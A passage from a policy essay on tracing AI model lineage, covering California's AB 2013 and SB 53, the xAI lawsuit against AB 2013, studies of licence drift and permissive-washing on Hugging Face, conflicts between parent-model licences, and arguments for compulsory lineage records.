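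### California's disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering at least 12 topics. These include where the data came from, when they were collected, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information.

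AB 2013 can cover descendant models that the EU's rules don't, because it has no compute threshold and counts anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning, as a developer. F1's maker would therefore have to describe its conversations between nurses and patients if it offered F1 to the public. But the disclosures the law requires are about data, and none covers parent models. The law also doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a system made only for them could be exempt.

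Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint about a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law violates its right to free speech. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, PPC Land (2026) reports. Mondaq stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

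xAI appealed. In July, California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose a product (*MLex's California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court (2026)*). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), published while the appeal was under way, expected an opinion later in the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

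The trade-secret argument seems weak, since AB 2013 requires only a summary. A law that made developers name parent models would probably be even easier to defend. "Built on Kimi K2.5" is a short fact that customers can understand, and it reveals little about how Cursor improved the model.

SB 53, another California law in force since January 2026, sets safety rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk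 of death or serious injury.

SB 53 adds safety evidence about a few very large models, but it doesn't require a list of parent models. B is more than 800 times too small to be covered. Even if B were large enough, the hospital might not hear about an incident involving it, because the state keeps individual incident reports confidential.

### Duties that travel with a licence

Laws cover some models in a lineage and skip others, but licence terms can follow the weights through every step. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied how often these terms get lost, a process they call licence drift. They collected the details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python programs that used them. By analysing the code, they excluded programs that mentioned a model without loading it.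 They then compared the licences at each end of every link:

| Link | Links checked | Conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 13,921 | 17.5% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 128,568 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 50,977 | 25.0% |

The 35.5% rate of conflicts between models and applications depends heavily on how you interpret one kind of licence. In 84.9% of those conflicts, the model had a licence written specifically for AI, often with limits on use, and the application had a permissive one. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%. Under the compatibility rules in the EU's licensing tool, which weren't designed for AI licences, it was 3.2%.

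Jewitt and colleagues regard their higher figure as more accurate because AI licences commonly require applications to pass on the original terms. This is a fair criticism of the older rules, but a program can load a model from Hugging Face without including a copy of it, and a developer who publishes only the program may not have distributed the model. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that developers ignore these licences than that a third of applications break them.

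Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 still require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub.

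According to the study, reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. The practical risk may be modest, since an uploader who labelled a model "MIT" would probably struggle to sue someone who relied on that label. The loss of attribution matters more, because a model's notice is a simple way to trace it. Even when a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice.

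### When two parents' licences conflict

Suppose model M has two parents: F1, licensed under Apache 2.0, and F2, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. M's maker can satisfy both licences by releasing M under F2's licence and keeping F1's notices. Because F2's stricter terms then apply to M, a company can't sell it.

If F1 has a different Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use and also requires adaptations to carry the same terms, then F1's licence requires M to allow commercial use, while F2's requires M not to allow it. No licence for M can satisfy both, so M's maker has to get special permission from one of the parents' owners, replace a parent, or not release M.

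Software can find such conflicts by listing the licences that each parent allows for its descendants and looking for one that appears on every list. A tool that Jewitt and colleagues built to do this found at least one acceptable licence for 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and models and 86.4% of those between models and applications. Resolving the rest requires a different parent or dataset. For example, if F2's maker trained it on data that nobody may use commercially, changing M's licence won't resolve the conflict.

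All this assumes that the licences bind M, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, or whether a weighted average of two models is an adaptation of both. A careful developer would assume that the terms apply, but the hospital shouldn't treat a conflict as proof that Q is illegal. The software can compare the licences of only the parents it knows about, so it will miss the conflict between F1 and F2 if M's page names only B.

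### Whether records should be compulsory

Voluntary record-keeping has worked poorly. Most models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the G7's elements for AI bills of materials are optional. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues that large technology companies control the information about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly. Another reason to require lineage records is that nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing one years later.

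The best argument against legal documentation requirements is the burden on small developers. The recommended lengths in the EU's documentation form add up to about 3,000 words, which is trivial for Google but far too much for a student who merges two models. This objection applies only to long forms, since the student's software could record the parent models' hashes and the merge coefficients automatically. A sensible law would require those few facts from everyone who distributes models commercially, and the full form only from large developers.

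Confidentiality is a reason to show different groups different parts of a record, as the EU already does. For S, the public could see the names and hashes of M and T, customers could also see the filters and test results, and authorities could see the training text itself. This would protect most of what a developer might reasonably want to hide. But customers would have to rely on authorities to check the confidential part, and an office with 36 evaluators can't check much of it. A company that buys a model for medical use should be able to pay an independent auditor to examine the same material under a confidentiality agreement.

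Anonymous uploaders are harder to regulate. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist may have no duties under it, and no authority can fine a person it can't identify. The Commission's guidelines also treat the uploader as the provider, even though the hub is the only party a regulator can easily find. Lawmakers could instead make large hubs refuse uploads with a blank parent field, while accepting "unknown" and "none". Some people would lie or move to another site, and a false "none" is worse than a blank. Hubs could catch some lies by comparing new weights with those of well-known base models, though some matches would be false.

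Buyers can press sellers for lineage information where regulators can't. In December 2025, the White House budget office told American federal agencies to obtain model, system or data cards from companies that sell them language models. These cards can omit a model's parents, so an agency that wants to know them has to ask separately. The hospital could likewise refuse to buy any model unless the contract names its parents and teachers and gives their hashes. If that information proved false, the hospital could sue for breach of contract even if no AI law applied to Q.
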